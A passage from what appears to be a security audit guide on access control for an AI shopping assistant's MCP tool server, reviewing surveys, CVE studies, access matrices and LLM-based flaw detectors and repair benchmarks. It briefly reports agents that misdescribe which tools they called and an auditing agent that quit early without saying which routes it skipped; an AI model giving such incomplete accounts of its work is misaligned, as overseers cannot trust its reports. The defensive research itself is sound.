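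The 46.4% also has a problem with its denominator, which includes 737 servers that the results list as neither secure nor insecure. The results list 2,846 servers as insecure and 2,554 as secure, so 52.7% of the servers that received a verdict were insecure. Developer tools are about average by this measure. The paper singles them out as especially worrying because 52% of them are insecure, but that percentage also leaves out the servers without a verdict.

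A more serious limit is that these are public code repositories, not deployments. About 85% of them had 50 or fewer stars, which GitHub users use to bookmark projects they like, and some may have no users. Many tool servers also run only on their user's own computer. Huang and colleagues assume that an attacker can reach the server after a legitimate user has authorized it. If only one person can reach the server, nobody else can use the stored authorization, but the same code becomes dangerous if someone later puts it on a network. An auditor therefore needs to know how the shop runs its tool server as well as what its code does.

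The checker also makes mistakes. On a sample of 100 projects, its recall for authorization was 92.3% in Python and 90.1% in JavaScript and TypeScript. If it misses an existing check, it may flag a secure server as insecure.

The researchers' data on well-known projects suggests that far fewer servers are seriously exposed than are flagged. Among servers with over 1,000 stars, the checker judged 43 of 66 insecure. In a preliminary analysis of 87 popular MCP-related projects, the researchers found 8 with authentication problems that could let an outsider run commands on the server. The two groups are not the same, and the second count covers only flaws with about the worst possible outcome, so a server outside that count could still leak orders. Even so, an auditor who reads "46.4% insecure" as "46.4% open to attack" would go well beyond the evidence.

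Their recommended remedy, creating a session for each connection and tying authorization to it, is already dated. The July 2026 version of the protocol has no sessions, so a server that follows that version has to establish the caller's identity from the credential on each request.

### Disclosed vulnerabilities

He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, studied published CVEs and got a result that seems to contradict the prediction. They found 119 records from January 2025 to February 2026 that mentioned MCP. Many had nothing to do with AI, because the initials have other meanings in fields such as chip packaging. After removing those, along with duplicates and incomplete records, they had 24 vulnerabilities. They attributed 18 to poor input validation, meaning that a program passed on what it received without checking that it was safe, and only 4 to inadequate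 access control. One is in both groups.

The number of access-control cases depends heavily on how the cases are classified. All five path traversals are listed under input validation, but OWASP counts path traversal as broken access control. Following OWASP on this point would raise the number of access-control cases from 4 to 9.

A good argument for OWASP's choice is that a directory limit is a rule about what a caller may reach. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied caller identity, give an example from the Filesystem MCP Server in *My Credentials, Please*. The server's check compared only the beginning of a path with the permitted directory, so it also admitted callers to neighbouring directories whose names started the same way. Their tests of other servers confirmed 150 cases in which a tool reached files outside its proper scope.

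The count can also go down. One of the four access-control cases is a shared secret written into the code, which is closer to an authentication failure. In another, a desktop application called Dive let a web link add a new tool server without enough confirmation from the user. The other two involve running commands and are somewhat like a missing check on a tool. He and colleagues could therefore have defended any count from 2 to 9 out of 24.

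The 24 are also an incomplete list of the MCP flaws disclosed in that period. The list omits a critical vulnerability in MCP Inspector, an official testing tool, that the paper mentions. The search ended in February 2026, before the nginx-ui and LiteLLM flaws were published. Only 11 of the 24 affect tool servers; the rest affect client applications and development kits.

A larger problem is that CVEs cover only the flaws people have looked for and found. Someone looking for command injection can search the code for functions that run commands and check whether a caller's text reaches them. A missing ownership check is much harder to find automatically because the right rule depends on the organization. We would therefore expect more CVEs for injection flaws even if missing access checks were just as common. He and colleagues rightly call their collection an early snapshot and warn against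 drawing conclusions about all MCP software.

### Why none of these rates compares with OWASP's

The 40.55% figure for tool servers and OWASP's 3.73% for web applications measure different things, so they don't show that tool servers are eleven times worse. The other figures also measure different things.

| Source | What it counts | Among |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, 3.73% | Applications with a given type of access-control weakness, averaged over the types | Applications that its contributors tested |
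| Zhou and colleagues, 40.55% | Servers that require no authentication | Live servers that two search engines had indexed |
| Zhou and colleagues, 119 of 119 | Servers with at least one of nine OAuth flaws | Testable servers with automatic registration |
| Huang and colleagues, 46.4% | Servers with insecure authorization in their code | Public repositories |
| He and colleagues, 4 of 24 | Vulnerabilities caused by inadequate access control | Disclosed MCP vulnerabilities |

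OWASP's average covers 40 types of weakness, including rare ones, so a figure for a single common condition could easily be higher. OWASP also files missing authentication under a different category. Somebody also chose to have the applications in its data tested, while many of the open tool servers are demonstrations.

A missing login isn't necessarily a fault, either. Most websites let visitors in without one, and the share that do isn't a failure rate. Zhou and colleagues could tell that the customer-records server was broken only because they could see what it contained. The fraction in the last row, from He and colleagues, is a share of vulnerabilities, not of servers, so it would be the same whether one tool server in ten had a flaw or one in ten thousand.

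Uneven checks are also easier for an audit to miss. nginx-ui's listening endpoint would have refused a request without credentials, and a tester who stopped there would have recorded that authentication worked.

No published study gives the share of tool servers that enforce a rule on some tools but not others. To measure it, researchers would need to find servers that enforce a rule on at least one tool and count how many of their other tools lack it. Huang and colleagues may already have the data, since MCPAuthChecker examines each tool separately, but they published only totals for servers.

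## Listing every route and writing down who may use it

An auditor of a single product can compare every tool with the rule that should govern it, which was not possible in the surveys of tool servers. This requires an inventory of every way to reach a tool, a record or a setting, and an access matrix listing who may use each function.

The inventory comes first because one line of code seldom proves that a check is missing. Duarte and colleagues point out that a query that fetches an invoice by number is wrong only if nothing elsewhere in the application already limits callers to their own invoices. Their benchmark applications have a median of 220 routes and a maximum of 999, so an auditor who relies on memory will lose track.

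### One order, six ways in

Ana reaches her order by asking the assistant, which calls a tool. The shop's other software reaches the same order by other routes. Suppose there are six routes in all.

| Way to the order | Identity it carries | Where an auditor would find it | Where it would be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order page on the website | Ana's login session | Code, gateway configuration, traffic logs | API documentation, tool listing |
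| API for the shop's phone app | Ana's token | Code, API documentation, traffic logs | Tool listing |
| "Show an order" tool | Depends on the set-up | Code, tool listing | API documentation |
| The tool server's old address, kept for older clients | Possibly none | Gateway configuration | Documentation for the current version |
| Internal order service that the warehouse uses | The warehouse system's key | Code, internal logs | Public gateway's configuration and logs |
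| Nightly job that emails delivery updates | The job's own account | Code, job scheduler | Gateway configuration, tool listing |

The old address is there because the Model Context Protocol (MCP) changed how its messages travel. Streamable HTTP replaced the original connection method in March 2025. The old method's formal deprecation in July 2026 gave developers a year to move, so some servers will keep their old addresses open into 2027. The old method also predates the protocol's OAuth rules, and a developer who added a login check to the new address may have forgotten the old one.

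A single address can accept several versions too. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires clients to put a version number in a header of every request, but a server that supports older clients may treat a request without the header as the March 2025 version. The changelog for the July 2026 release (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires every server to list the versions it accepts in response to a discovery call, so auditors can get the list from the server. The inventory should have a separate line for each version that works. The discovery call won't reveal a second server at another address, so the auditor still has to look for old addresses in the gateway configuration.

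The nightly job takes no requests from customers, but it uses its own account to read every order, and a wrong email address on an order would make it send one customer's updates to another. Jobs can also do much of a product's work. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts MCP, describes a set-up at GitHub in which the tool server can only read and a separate job with its own permissions carries out the writes. The design is sensible, but an inventory of the tool server alone would miss every function that changes anything.

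### What each source leaves out

No single source lists all six ways to the order, so the auditor has to reconcile several.

| Source | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Routes and tools that the shop's developers wrote, including ones nobody uses | Tools that depend on configuration; other companies' servers; forgotten copies of the program |
| Gateway configuration | Addresses open to the outside and the checks in front of them | Traffic that bypasses the gateway; separate functions, if one rule forwards a whole group of addresses |
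| API documentation | Routes that the developers meant outsiders to use | Internal, experimental and retired routes that still work |
| Tool listing | Tools that one caller can see at one moment | Tools hidden from that caller; everything that isn't a tool |
| Traffic logs | Routes that people and programs have used, including forgotten ones | Routes nobody used in that period; traffic that the shop doesn't log |

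The auditor should start with the entries that differ between these sources. The shop may be able to delete a route that appears in the code but never in the logs. A route in the logs but not in the code might belong to an old release that nobody shut down, or to another team's server.

Some servers are in none of the five sources. OWASP's draft list of MCP risks includes "shadow" servers, which developers or researchers start for an experiment, often with default credentials, outside the organization's security rules. The shop can look for them by scanning its own network and checking its cloud bills. The server that exposed more than 5,000 customer records was meant for internal use, so an auditor shouldn't leave a server out because somebody calls it internal.

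For each route, the inventory should record how it receives the caller's identity, which account it uses to call the next system, and who maintains it. A route with no maintainer is worth reporting even before anyone tests it.

### Why tools are harder to list than pages

Most web pages have their own address, so a list of addresses is close to a list of functions. A tool server that uses Streamable HTTP receives every call at the same address, so the shop's 12 tools might appear as a single line in the gateway configuration. Under the July 2026 version, the gateway can log the tool's name from the request header. A server can also have clients copy chosen arguments into headers, so the shop could log the order number with each call. Logs of older clients' traffic may contain only the address.

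Tools are also hard to find in code. The checker that Huang and colleagues built has to recognize seven ways of registering a tool. In the simplest, the developer puts a marker above the function, which a text search will find. Another turns existing web routes into tools, so the same function can then be called either as a route or as a tool. In a third, the program builds its list of tools while it is running, and the contents may depend on a configuration file, so an auditor can't tell from the program's code alone which tools will be on the list.

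The auditor could instead ask the running server for its tools, as any client does, but the server may not list them all. According to *Scope-based tool loading* from Okta, which sells login services, the company's tool server silently leaves out of the list any tool that the caller's token doesn't cover. Adobe advises developers to leave internal, deprecated and feature-flagged tools off the list or clearly mark them as not recommended. MuleSoft, whose software connects companies' systems, offers a setting that keeps most tools off the initial list and lets the client find them through a search tool.

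A caller who knows a hidden tool's name can still try to use it, so hiding a tool is not an access check. Okta also refuses the call when the token lacks the required scope, and an auditor needs to test that refusal.

The shop's auditor should therefore request the list four times, as a visitor, a customer, a staff member and an administrator, and compare each copy with the code. The July 2026 version no longer lets the list vary between connections, but it can still vary with the caller's credentials. The auditor also needs a fresh copy each time. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, a page of documentation for Python developers, explains that a client may reuse a stored list for as long as the server allows, up to 24 hours. If the server has marked the list as public, a shared gateway may give one user's copy to another. The page warns developers never to use this marking as access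 control.

An assistant's answer about which tools it has may be wrong. Hao and Tan (2026) warn in *MCP Pitfall Lab* that an agent's account of the tools it called can omit, rename or misdescribe them, so their testing framework relies on recorded protocol messages.

Hao and Tan also propose an inventory format for tool servers. Each entry records a tool's description, its parameters and which of them are high-risk, whether the tool supplies sensitive data or sends data elsewhere, and whether the server validates inputs and keeps logs. Their checker used only these entries to look for four kinds of developer mistake, and it had an F1 score of 0.727. F1 combines missed mistakes and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. They tested the checker on three workflows of their own, so it might do better or worse on the shop.

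Two further kinds of mistake were visible only in records of actual runs: the agent passing data from one tool to another, and text from an image ending up in a tool call. An inventory would list the shop's tool for reading support tickets and its tool for issuing refunds, but it would not show that a sentence in a ticket can influence a refund.

### The access matrix

The assistant has 12 functions that take no record identifier (4 tools, 2 document sources and 6 settings), and each is one case in the matrix. The 8 tools that take an identifier need two cases each, one for the caller's own record and one for someone else's, because a customer should usually be allowed to use a tool only on their own record. The matrix therefore has 12 + (8 × 2) = 28 cases for each of the four kinds of caller, or 28 × 4 = 112 cells.

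Here are seven of the 28 rows.

| Case | Visitor | Customer | Staff | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the catalogue | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Show an order: own | Deny | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Show an order: someone else's | Deny | Deny | Allow | Undecided |
| Issue a refund: own order | Deny | Allow once the goods are back | Undecided | Undecided |
| Issue a refund: someone else's order | Deny | Deny | Allow once the goods are back | Undecided |
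| Search past support conversations | Deny | Own conversations only | Allow | Undecided |
| Edit account roles | Deny | Deny | Deny | Allow |

Splitting refunds into two rows raises the question of whether staff members who also shop there should be able to approve their own refunds. The shop may never have considered this. With a single row, the auditor would have written "allow" for staff without raising the question.

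Administrators shouldn't be approved automatically in every cell either, because the person who manages the assistant's settings may have no reason to read customers' conversations. For visitors, "own" can only mean an order placed without an account. If the shop doesn't accept such orders, 8 cells disappear and 104 remain.

Searching past conversations counts as one case because the caller supplies no record number. But a search may return other people's conversations along with Ana's, so besides "allow", the customer's cell has to state which results she may see.

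The matrix has no column for the route, since Ana's right to see an order shouldn't depend on whether she uses the website or the assistant. A full test still has to check each cell on every route that accepts requests. Showing an order takes up 8 cells, and five of the six routes to the order accept requests, so fully testing that function takes 40 requests.

### Who decides an empty cell

The shop's two written rules, read strictly, settle only 27 of the 112 cells. The rule that only administrators may change settings covers 24, and the rule that customers may see only their own orders covers 3: a customer viewing their own order, viewing someone else's, and listing their own.

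The auditor can draft access rules for many of the other 85 routes from evidence. The website may already let customers open only their own invoices. The database probably links each order to an account, and the company may have promised in its privacy notice that only support staff read conversations.

Inferring the rules from the assistant's code is riskier. If all 8 tools lack an ownership check, the code is consistent with a rule that everyone may see every order. Inference works better when only some tools check ownership, because those tools suggest what the developers intended for the others. Duarte and colleagues' program infers rules from code, but it reports each apparent violation to the application's maintainers, who decide whether it is real.

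The final decision belongs to the person responsible for the function or the data. For refunds, that might be the head of support. The developer who wrote the refund tool can explain what it does but will probably assume its current behaviour is correct. The auditor shouldn't decide either, because they would then be checking the shop against their own preferences.

The shop should make these decisions before the tests, because someone who has already seen the product allow a request can easily write "allow" in the cell and record a pass. If nobody will decide, the cell should stay marked as undecided. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, the product should refuse such requests in the meantime. If it allows one, the auditor has found a missing rule, which the shop must settle before anyone can call the check broken.

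### Why a sample is not enough

A security tester short of time may want to test only a sample of routes, as financial auditors often do with transactions. A random sample is good for estimating how common a fault is, but it can easily miss a fault that occurs in only a few places.

Suppose a product has 200 routes, of which 22 are unprotected (the number of open endpoints found in one real product), and a tester picks 20 at random. The first pick has a 178/200 chance of being protected. If it is, the second has a 177/199 chance, and so on. Multiplying the 20 fractions gives 0.086, so the tester misses all 22 unprotected routes about 9% of the time. If only one route is unprotected, the chance of missing it is 180/200, or 90%.

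| Unprotected routes out of 200 | Chance that a sample of 20 misses them all | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 9% | 25 |
| 5 | 59% | 90 |
| 2 | 81% | 155 |
| 1 | 90% | 190 |

Products such as nginx-ui and OpenReview, which had checks on most routes but a gap somewhere, belong near the bottom of the table. A tester who has to run 190 tests might as well run the last ten.

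A test that finds one unprotected route can still miss others. In the product with 22 unprotected routes, a sample of 20 routes includes about two of them on average. If the developers fixed only the routes in the tester's report, about 20 would stay open.

Experienced testers try new routes first, or routes that change data, rather than picking at random. They do better than the table if the gaps are where they expect, though OpenReview's flaw was in a search that only read data. There is no way to calculate how much better they do. However, the table overstates what testing finds in one respect, because it assumes that a test of an unprotected route always reveals the fault, even to a tester who uses only their own records.

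If one of the assistant's 112 cells is faulty, a random sample of 20 would include it 18% of the time. With so few cells, the shop has little reason to sample, because a script can send every request after someone sets up the accounts and test records. A product with 200 routes and four kinds of caller needs at least 800 requests, which is still a small job for a script. Most of the human work is deciding whether each cell should allow access.

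### Published criteria

A client may want to see the shop's product measured against something the shop didn't write. OWASP publishes most of the candidates.

| Document | Version | What it contains | Use in the shop's audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) | 5.0.0, May 2025 | Testable requirements for web applications and services | Website, API and settings pages |
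| AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) | 1.0 | 191 testable requirements for AI systems | Tool server and document search |
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | 2026 | Ranked risks | Choosing what to test first |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | 2026 | Risks of AI agents | Choosing what to test first |
| MCP Top 10 | Beta | Risks of MCP systems | Labelling findings |
| Agentic risk scoring | 0.8 | Scores for the severity of risks | Rating findings |

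Only the two verification standards contain requirements that a product can pass or fail. OWASP (2025) wrote the application standard for web applications and web services of all types, so it covers the parts of the shop that don't involve a model. At its strictest level, it requires that access to administrative interfaces not depend on the caller's network location alone. The nginx-ui endpoint for tool calls would have failed this requirement because it checked only the caller's network location.

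The AI standard follows the same model and has three levels. OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most production systems and lists customer-facing AI as an example, so the shop's assistant should meet at least that level. The consultant Beard notes in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that the MCP chapter covers token checks on every request, authorization for each tool and a list of approved servers. A draft of that chapter also required servers to check that the user's token covers the specific arguments in a call. In the shop's case, the server would check that the order number belongs to Ana's account.

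The same draft required servers to show users only the tools they may use. A shop that complies will be safer, but an auditor who logs in as a customer will not see the tools that customers may not use.

Auditors should state which version of the AI standard they used, because the numbering can change. During drafting, the requirement about arguments moved from 10.2.7 to 10.2.4. OWASP recommends references that include the version, such as v1.0-C9.4.3. The draft also had requirements about sessions, but the July 2026 version of MCP no longer has sessions. An auditor can't test those requirements on a server that has moved to the new version, but could apply some of them to the handles that replaced sessions.

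The risk lists are useful earlier, when an auditor decides where to begin. For its latest list on language-model applications, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) compared experts' rankings with thousands of real incidents. Excessive agency, the risk of giving a model more power than its task needs, is now third. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* recommends an inventory of agents that includes their permissions and data access, though the company sells security products and has an interest in the advice. An auditor can group findings under the seventh entry on the MCP list, "Insufficient Authentication & Authorization", but the entry doesn't define what counts as a pass. In its scoring document, OWASP puts tool misuse and access-control violations first among the risks of AI agents. Experts ranked these risks by severity, so the order doesn't show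 how often they occur.

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, covers how an organization governs its risks. An auditor could cite it to argue that each empty cell needs a responsible person, but would need the AI verification standard for the test itself. *Securing the Integration Protocol*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, is a guide for companies that already use the center's security controls. Its main principle is that a model's request is not an authorization decision, and it makes the server or gateway responsible for checking tokens and access lists.

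These documents can require the shop to check every tool call, but they can't settle whether staff may refund their own orders. An auditor could also test one tool, find a check, and mark the requirement as met for all 12. The record of results should therefore have an entry for each cell of the matrix and each route, with the published requirement beside it.

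## Reading the code for missing and wrong checks

The access matrix lists what the shop wants to allow, and reading the code is one way to learn what the product actually allows. Reading the code can cover tools and settings that no test account has ever used. For each route, a reviewer has to find the line that should stop an unauthorized caller and work out whether it does.

### What a correct check has to do

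Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, define a correct check for records that a request selects, such as an order chosen by its number. On every path through the code, before the access takes effect, a check must:

- act for the authenticated caller
- concern the record that the code then accesses
- end the request if it fails
- be strong enough for the operation

To measure strength, they rank authority over a record as none (0), read (1), write (2) or full (3). Reading needs level 1, and changing, deleting or creating needs level 2. An access to record o is sound if authority(o) ≥ need(operation) on every path that reaches the access. Only a check that meets the other three requirements adds to authority(o).

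A check on a change must run before the statement that makes the change, but a check on a read only has to run before the data leaves the endpoint. The shop's code may therefore fetch a stranger's order, compare its owner with Ana and then refuse to show it. If the code cancels the order before comparing the owner, the check comes too late.

Yang and colleagues built a program, FLINT, based on this definition and used it to find 112 previously unknown flaws in popular open-source web applications. They confirmed each one on a local copy with two low-privilege accounts. The table sorts the flaws by what went wrong, with invented examples from the shop.

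| What went wrong | Example in the shop | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| The check concerns the wrong record | The code confirms that Ana owns her account, then cancels whatever order number she sent | 41 |
| There is no check | The code shows any order to anyone who is logged in | 40 |
| The request names the caller | The code compares the order's owner with a customer number in the request | 12 |
| A failed check doesn't end the request | The code logs "not the owner" and carries on | 9 |
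| The check is too weak | Permission to view an order lets staff refund it | 5 |
| The check misses some records | The code checks the first order in a batch and cancels them all | 4 |
| The request sets the owner | The code lets Ana file a return under another customer's account | 1 |

Only 40 of the 112 flaws had no check, so a reviewer who searches only for routes without a check could miss most of the other 72. Reads accounted for 82 of the flaws, which is a reason to review functions that read data as well as those that change it.

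A valid check can also be in the wrong place. In a separate test on 69 endpoints with known flaws, FLINT flagged 61. With the part that follows paths switched off, FLINT counted a valid check wherever it appeared and flagged only 49. The code for the 12 endpoints it no longer flagged contained a valid check that ran after the access, ran on a different branch, or had an option that let the caller skip it.

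### A permission check that approves everyone

One of the 112 flaws was in a business-intelligence platform. Its users can create personal access tokens, credentials that let scripts and other programs use the platform on their behalf, and can later delete a token by giving its identifier. The deletion code works in four steps:

1. It confirms that the user is logged in.
2. It builds a description of the token from the user's own organization, the user's own account number and the identifier in the request.
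3. It calls a permission library to decide whether the user may delete a token that fits this description, and it ends the request if the answer is no.
4. It deletes the stored token with that identifier.

The permission check uses the right library and operation, and a refusal ends the request, but the code never reads the stored token. It always passes the current user to the library as the token's owner, so the library approves every request. Any logged-in user who learns the identifier of someone else's token can delete it, even in another organization, and the programs that depend on it stop working.

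The same platform has a function that replaces a token with a new one, and its check is correct. It searches only the user's own tokens, so a request for someone else's finds nothing. Comparing the two functions would have given a reviewer a good clue to the flaw in the other.

Yang and colleagues showed the deletion code to the language model that FLINT uses and asked for authorization flaws. It reported none. When they asked whether anything restricted the deletion, it cited the permission check. People can also mistake this check for a sound one, because the code looks like a textbook example. Reviewers can catch the mistake by tracing each value in a check back to its source, whether that is the caller's login, the request or the stored record. A sound ownership check compares a value from the login with one from the stored record.

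### Why general rules find injection but not this

In SQL injection, text from a request reaches a database query in a form that can change the query. Duarte and colleagues point out that this is wrong in every application. The makers of a code scanner can therefore write one rule per language to trace unchecked text from requests to database queries.

Authorization has no such rule, as the invoice page showed. *A Survey of Prevent and Detect Access Control Vulnerabilities* (Zhong, 2023) notes that an injection attack needs specially crafted input, while a request that exploits a missing access check usually looks normal.

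Duarte and colleagues ran two well-known scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, on applications with 30 disclosed access-control flaws. Semgrep produced 6,398 findings. Of these, 66 were in a relevant file or on an affected route, and none of those described a disclosed flaw. CodeQL didn't find any of the flaws either.

This is partly because of which rules exist. Yang and colleagues found no CodeQL rule for object-level authorization that they could use, since the only one is for C#. In their tests, Semgrep flagged 17.1% of flawed endpoints and 16.2% of the same endpoints after a fix. A clean scan from such a tool is still useful evidence about injection, but it is almost no evidence about whether customers can open each other's orders.

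### Earlier detectors

Researchers have long tried to obtain the missing rule, either by asking developers for it or by inferring it from the application. *Nemesis* (Dalton, Kozyrakis and Zeldovich, 2009) takes the first approach. According to Zhong, Nemesis follows login data through a running application to work out when a user has proved their identity. It then enforces rules about who may use which files and data, but developers must write those rules themselves.

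RoleCast (2011) needs no written rules. It groups an application's files by the user role they serve and learns which variables the code in each group usually tests before a sensitive operation. It then reports the places where that test is missing. MACE (2014) requires developers only to mark the variables that hold user identities, roles and other session data. It compares the conditions under which different paths reach the same data and reports any mismatch.

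RoleCast and MACE both rely on developers getting most of the checks right, so they would report nothing if all 8 of the shop's record tools lacked an ownership check.

BolaRay (2024) looks for object-level flaws by comparing an application with four common ways of deciding who may use a database record. It works only on PHP applications. Zhong rates detectors that look for inconsistencies as needing little human effort and having broad coverage but low accuracy. Monitoring a running application, as Nemesis does, takes a lot of human effort and has narrow coverage but high accuracy.

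### One route at a time

A language model can also infer the rule from the code behind a route. For example, if the code shows that each invoice belongs to an account, the model can infer that only that account should be able to open it. ABSENTIA, a system by Duarte and colleagues, is designed to make a model do this for every route.

ABSENTIA first maps the application. One agent identifies the framework, the database libraries and how the application decides who may see which records. Two more agents work out how this application declares its routes, reads requests and identifies callers. An ordinary text search then uses their answers to find every match and build a map of the routes and the code that handles them.

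Next, a separate agent reads each route. It lists the properties the route should guarantee, finds the code meant to enforce each one, and tries to describe a request that the code would accept but the property forbids. If it succeeds, it reports a finding with the relevant lines of code. ABSENTIA never runs the application, so a person still needs to confirm each finding.

The researchers tested ABSENTIA on 30 flaws disclosed since the start of 2025, from 25 open-source applications in three languages. For each flaw, they had the version of the application that contained it and the version that fixed it. ABSENTIA found 19 of the flaws, and for 17 of those it correctly did not report the flaw in the fixed version. The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which ones produced the result.

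| Set-up | Disclosed flaws found, of 30 | Average reports per application | Reports confirmed by a second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent told to audit the whole application | 3 | 6 | 73.6% |
| Agent sent to each route in turn | 18 | 119 | 40.5% |
| Full ABSENTIA | 19 | 77 | 50.8% |

Sending the agent to each route accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The unguided agent had a budget of 200 steps but used 59 on average. In 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it considered the audit finished, and in the other six it ran out of room for more text. It did not record which routes it had skipped, so readers of its report could not tell whether it had checked a route and found it sound or had never opened it.

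A stronger model made less difference. ABSENTIA normally runs on MiniMax-2.5, a model that companies can run on their own machines. Of its 11 misses, three were on routes missing from its map, and eight were on routes that an agent read without reporting the flaw. When both stages were repeated with Claude Sonnet 5, a more capable model, ABSENTIA recovered none of the three missing routes. On the 27 mapped routes, it found 22 flaws instead of 19, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

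On this evidence, someone planning a review gains more from a complete list of routes than from a better model. But the researchers didn't give Sonnet 5 a whole application without guidance, and it might have found more than the three that MiniMax-2.5 found.

The 51% confirmation rate also needs some care because it comes from the second model, Claude Opus 4.8, which read up to 20 reports per application and decided whether the code supported them. A human security reviewer then repeated 100 of its decisions without seeing its answers. Of the ABSENTIA reports that both treated as being about authorization, the reviewer confirmed 42% and the model confirmed 50%. The reviewer also found ABSENTIA's reports no more accurate than those of the simpler set-up, so the extra step of describing a forbidden request may only reduce the number of reports.

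Even if only 42% of them were correct, 77 reports per application would include about 32 real problems, though some could be trivial. The researchers haven't sorted through them. The benchmark counts only whether a tool found one known flaw, and the applications probably have others that nobody has disclosed.

Results also vary between runs. The researchers ran ABSENTIA five times on each of eight smaller applications, and 68% of the runs found the disclosed flaw. At least one of the five runs found it in six of the applications, but all five found it in only four.

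At MiniMax-2.5's prices, reading each route cost about $0.20 and a typical application $44. At that rate, the shop could have all 12 of its tools read for about $2.40, so it wouldn't need to check only a sample to save money. Confirming the findings would take far more of the auditor's time.

### Checking a model's claims against the code

FLINT also goes through an application endpoint by endpoint. The language model lists the records a request can select, what the code does with them, and the lines that restrict the caller, but it doesn't decide whether the endpoint is safe. FLINT accepts the listed records and operations without checking them, because a mistaken entry can only cause a false alarm, but it accepts a restriction only after a separate program has confirmed it in the code.

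That program traces the values in each cited line to their origins and computes the caller's authority on every path. If an operation remains unprotected, FLINT sends the model an objection, and the model can cite more code in reply. In the token-deletion case, the model cited the permission check to show that the deletion was protected, but the program rejected this because none of the values in the check came from the stored token.

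Yang and colleagues compared FLINT with other reviewers on 69 endpoints, each in a flawed version and a fixed version. One was the model FLINT uses, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which read the same code and gave its own verdict. The researchers also ran that model inside two coding agents, Claude Code and the Codex CLI. They had each agent review one endpoint at a time but let it read the whole application.

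A reviewer's silence about an endpoint should lower an auditor's suspicion, and these results show roughly by how much. Suppose the auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that an endpoint is flawed. If a reviewer flags a share v of flawed endpoints and a share f of fixed ones, Bayes' rule gives the chance of a flaw after the reviewer reports nothing:

0.1(1 − v) / [0.1(1 − v) + 0.9(1 − f)]

For the model alone, v is 0.467 and f is 0.111, so the result is 0.0533 / (0.0533 + 0.8001), or about 6.2%.

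| Reviewer | Flawed versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged | Chance of a flaw after "no problem found" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 17.1% | 16.2% | 9.9% |
| Model alone, same code as FLINT | 46.7% | 11.1% | 6.2% |
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% | 2.2% |
| Claude Code, one endpoint | 91.9% | 12.3% | 1.0% |
| Codex CLI, one endpoint | 97.1% | 22.9% | 0.4% |

An auditor learns very little when the model alone finds no problem. The coding agents did better than FLINT, though Claude Code cost four to five times as much per endpoint. All these reviewers except Semgrep used the same model, so a large part of the difference comes from how much code the model could read and what it was asked to do with that code. These results and ABSENTIA's suggest giving an agent one route at a time and letting it follow that route through the rest of the code.

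The low percentages at the bottom of the table are probably too optimistic, because they come from publicly known flaws and a reviewer can flag a flawed endpoint for the wrong reason. On 41 newly discovered flaws, Claude Code flagged 34 endpoints but identified the flaw in only 21. The Codex CLI flagged 40 and identified the flaw in 23, and FLINT flagged 33 and identified it in 28. A shop that acted on a wrong explanation might fix something harmless and leave the flaw in place. The comparison on new flaws may favour FLINT, because its own researchers found them.

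The researchers also developed FLINT while running it on the 69 pairs, so its 85.2% may not hold on new code. Switching to the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro reduced the share of pairs FLINT told apart from 62.8% to 29.6%. The larger model more often failed to list any record access, and the researchers had written their instructions with the smaller model. A team that changes the model behind its review tool should therefore test the tool again, even if the new model is generally better.

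When FLINT clears an endpoint, it can identify the lines that protect each access it examined. In a test with 2,926 deliberately false claims, it never cleared an access known to be unprotected. But FLINT can't check an access that the model leaves off its list. In five complete applications, it cleared 335 of 786 endpoints, and 10 of the cleared endpoints might contain an access it never examined.

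It is also noisy. In the same five applications, 385 endpoints had at least one firm finding, so a reviewer has to rely on FLINT's ranking. The researchers read the 24 findings for which the model had described an attack. They judged 8 real or plausible, 7 low-impact and 9 mistaken.

### Repairing the flaws

A missing check often takes only a line or two to add, but someone has to choose the right rule and apply it everywhere. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, tested whether language models could do this for 46 known flaws in six web applications. (They call their benchmark BAC-Bench, as Duarte and colleagues do theirs, but the two contain different flaws.)

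The researchers define a good repair as one after which the code denies requests that exploit the reported flaw and still allows every legitimate request it allowed before. They tested each repair by attempting the original attack and by having a legitimate user do something similar.

Eight models each had one attempt to repair each flaw, working from the files that the official repair had changed. On average they repaired 37.68%. More than a third of their repairs were so badly formatted that the researchers couldn't apply them to the code. Showing the models the resulting error messages and letting them open other files raised the average to 66.03%. Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, 78.99%.

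These aids also narrowed the gap between models. The best model led the worst by 35 percentage points in the single attempt and by 17 with both aids. Opus 4.8 rose from 30.43% to 75.36% without any change to the model. Some of these figures may be too high, because most of the flaws became public around 2022 and the official fixes may have been in the models' training data.

Among the repairs that the researchers could apply, 810 failed at least one test. Of these, 588 worked for legitimate users but didn't stop the attack, 169 stopped the attack but also shut out legitimate users, and 53 failed both tests. The most common fault was enforcing the wrong rule, and the least common was putting the check in the wrong place. Models can usually find where a check belongs but have more trouble working out who should pass it. The completed access matrix would give them that information.

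Official repairs can be wrong too, and five of the 46 failed at least one of the tests. OpenEMR, a medical records program, had let receptionists view and change prescriptions. Its developers added a permission check in March 2023 but gave it the wrong internal name for the permission, so the check refused doctors as well. The mistake lasted until a user complained in May that doctors couldn't write prescriptions.

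Another official repair passed both tests but was incomplete. In 2023, the developers of Apache InLong, a system for moving data between programs, added missing checks to the functions that stop, restart and delete a data source. A separate function for forced deletion had the same flaw, which went unfixed for more than three years. Liu and colleagues noticed it because several models had added a check there without being told to. An auditor who confirms a repair on one of the shop's tools should also read the neighbouring tools.

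### What is known about tool servers

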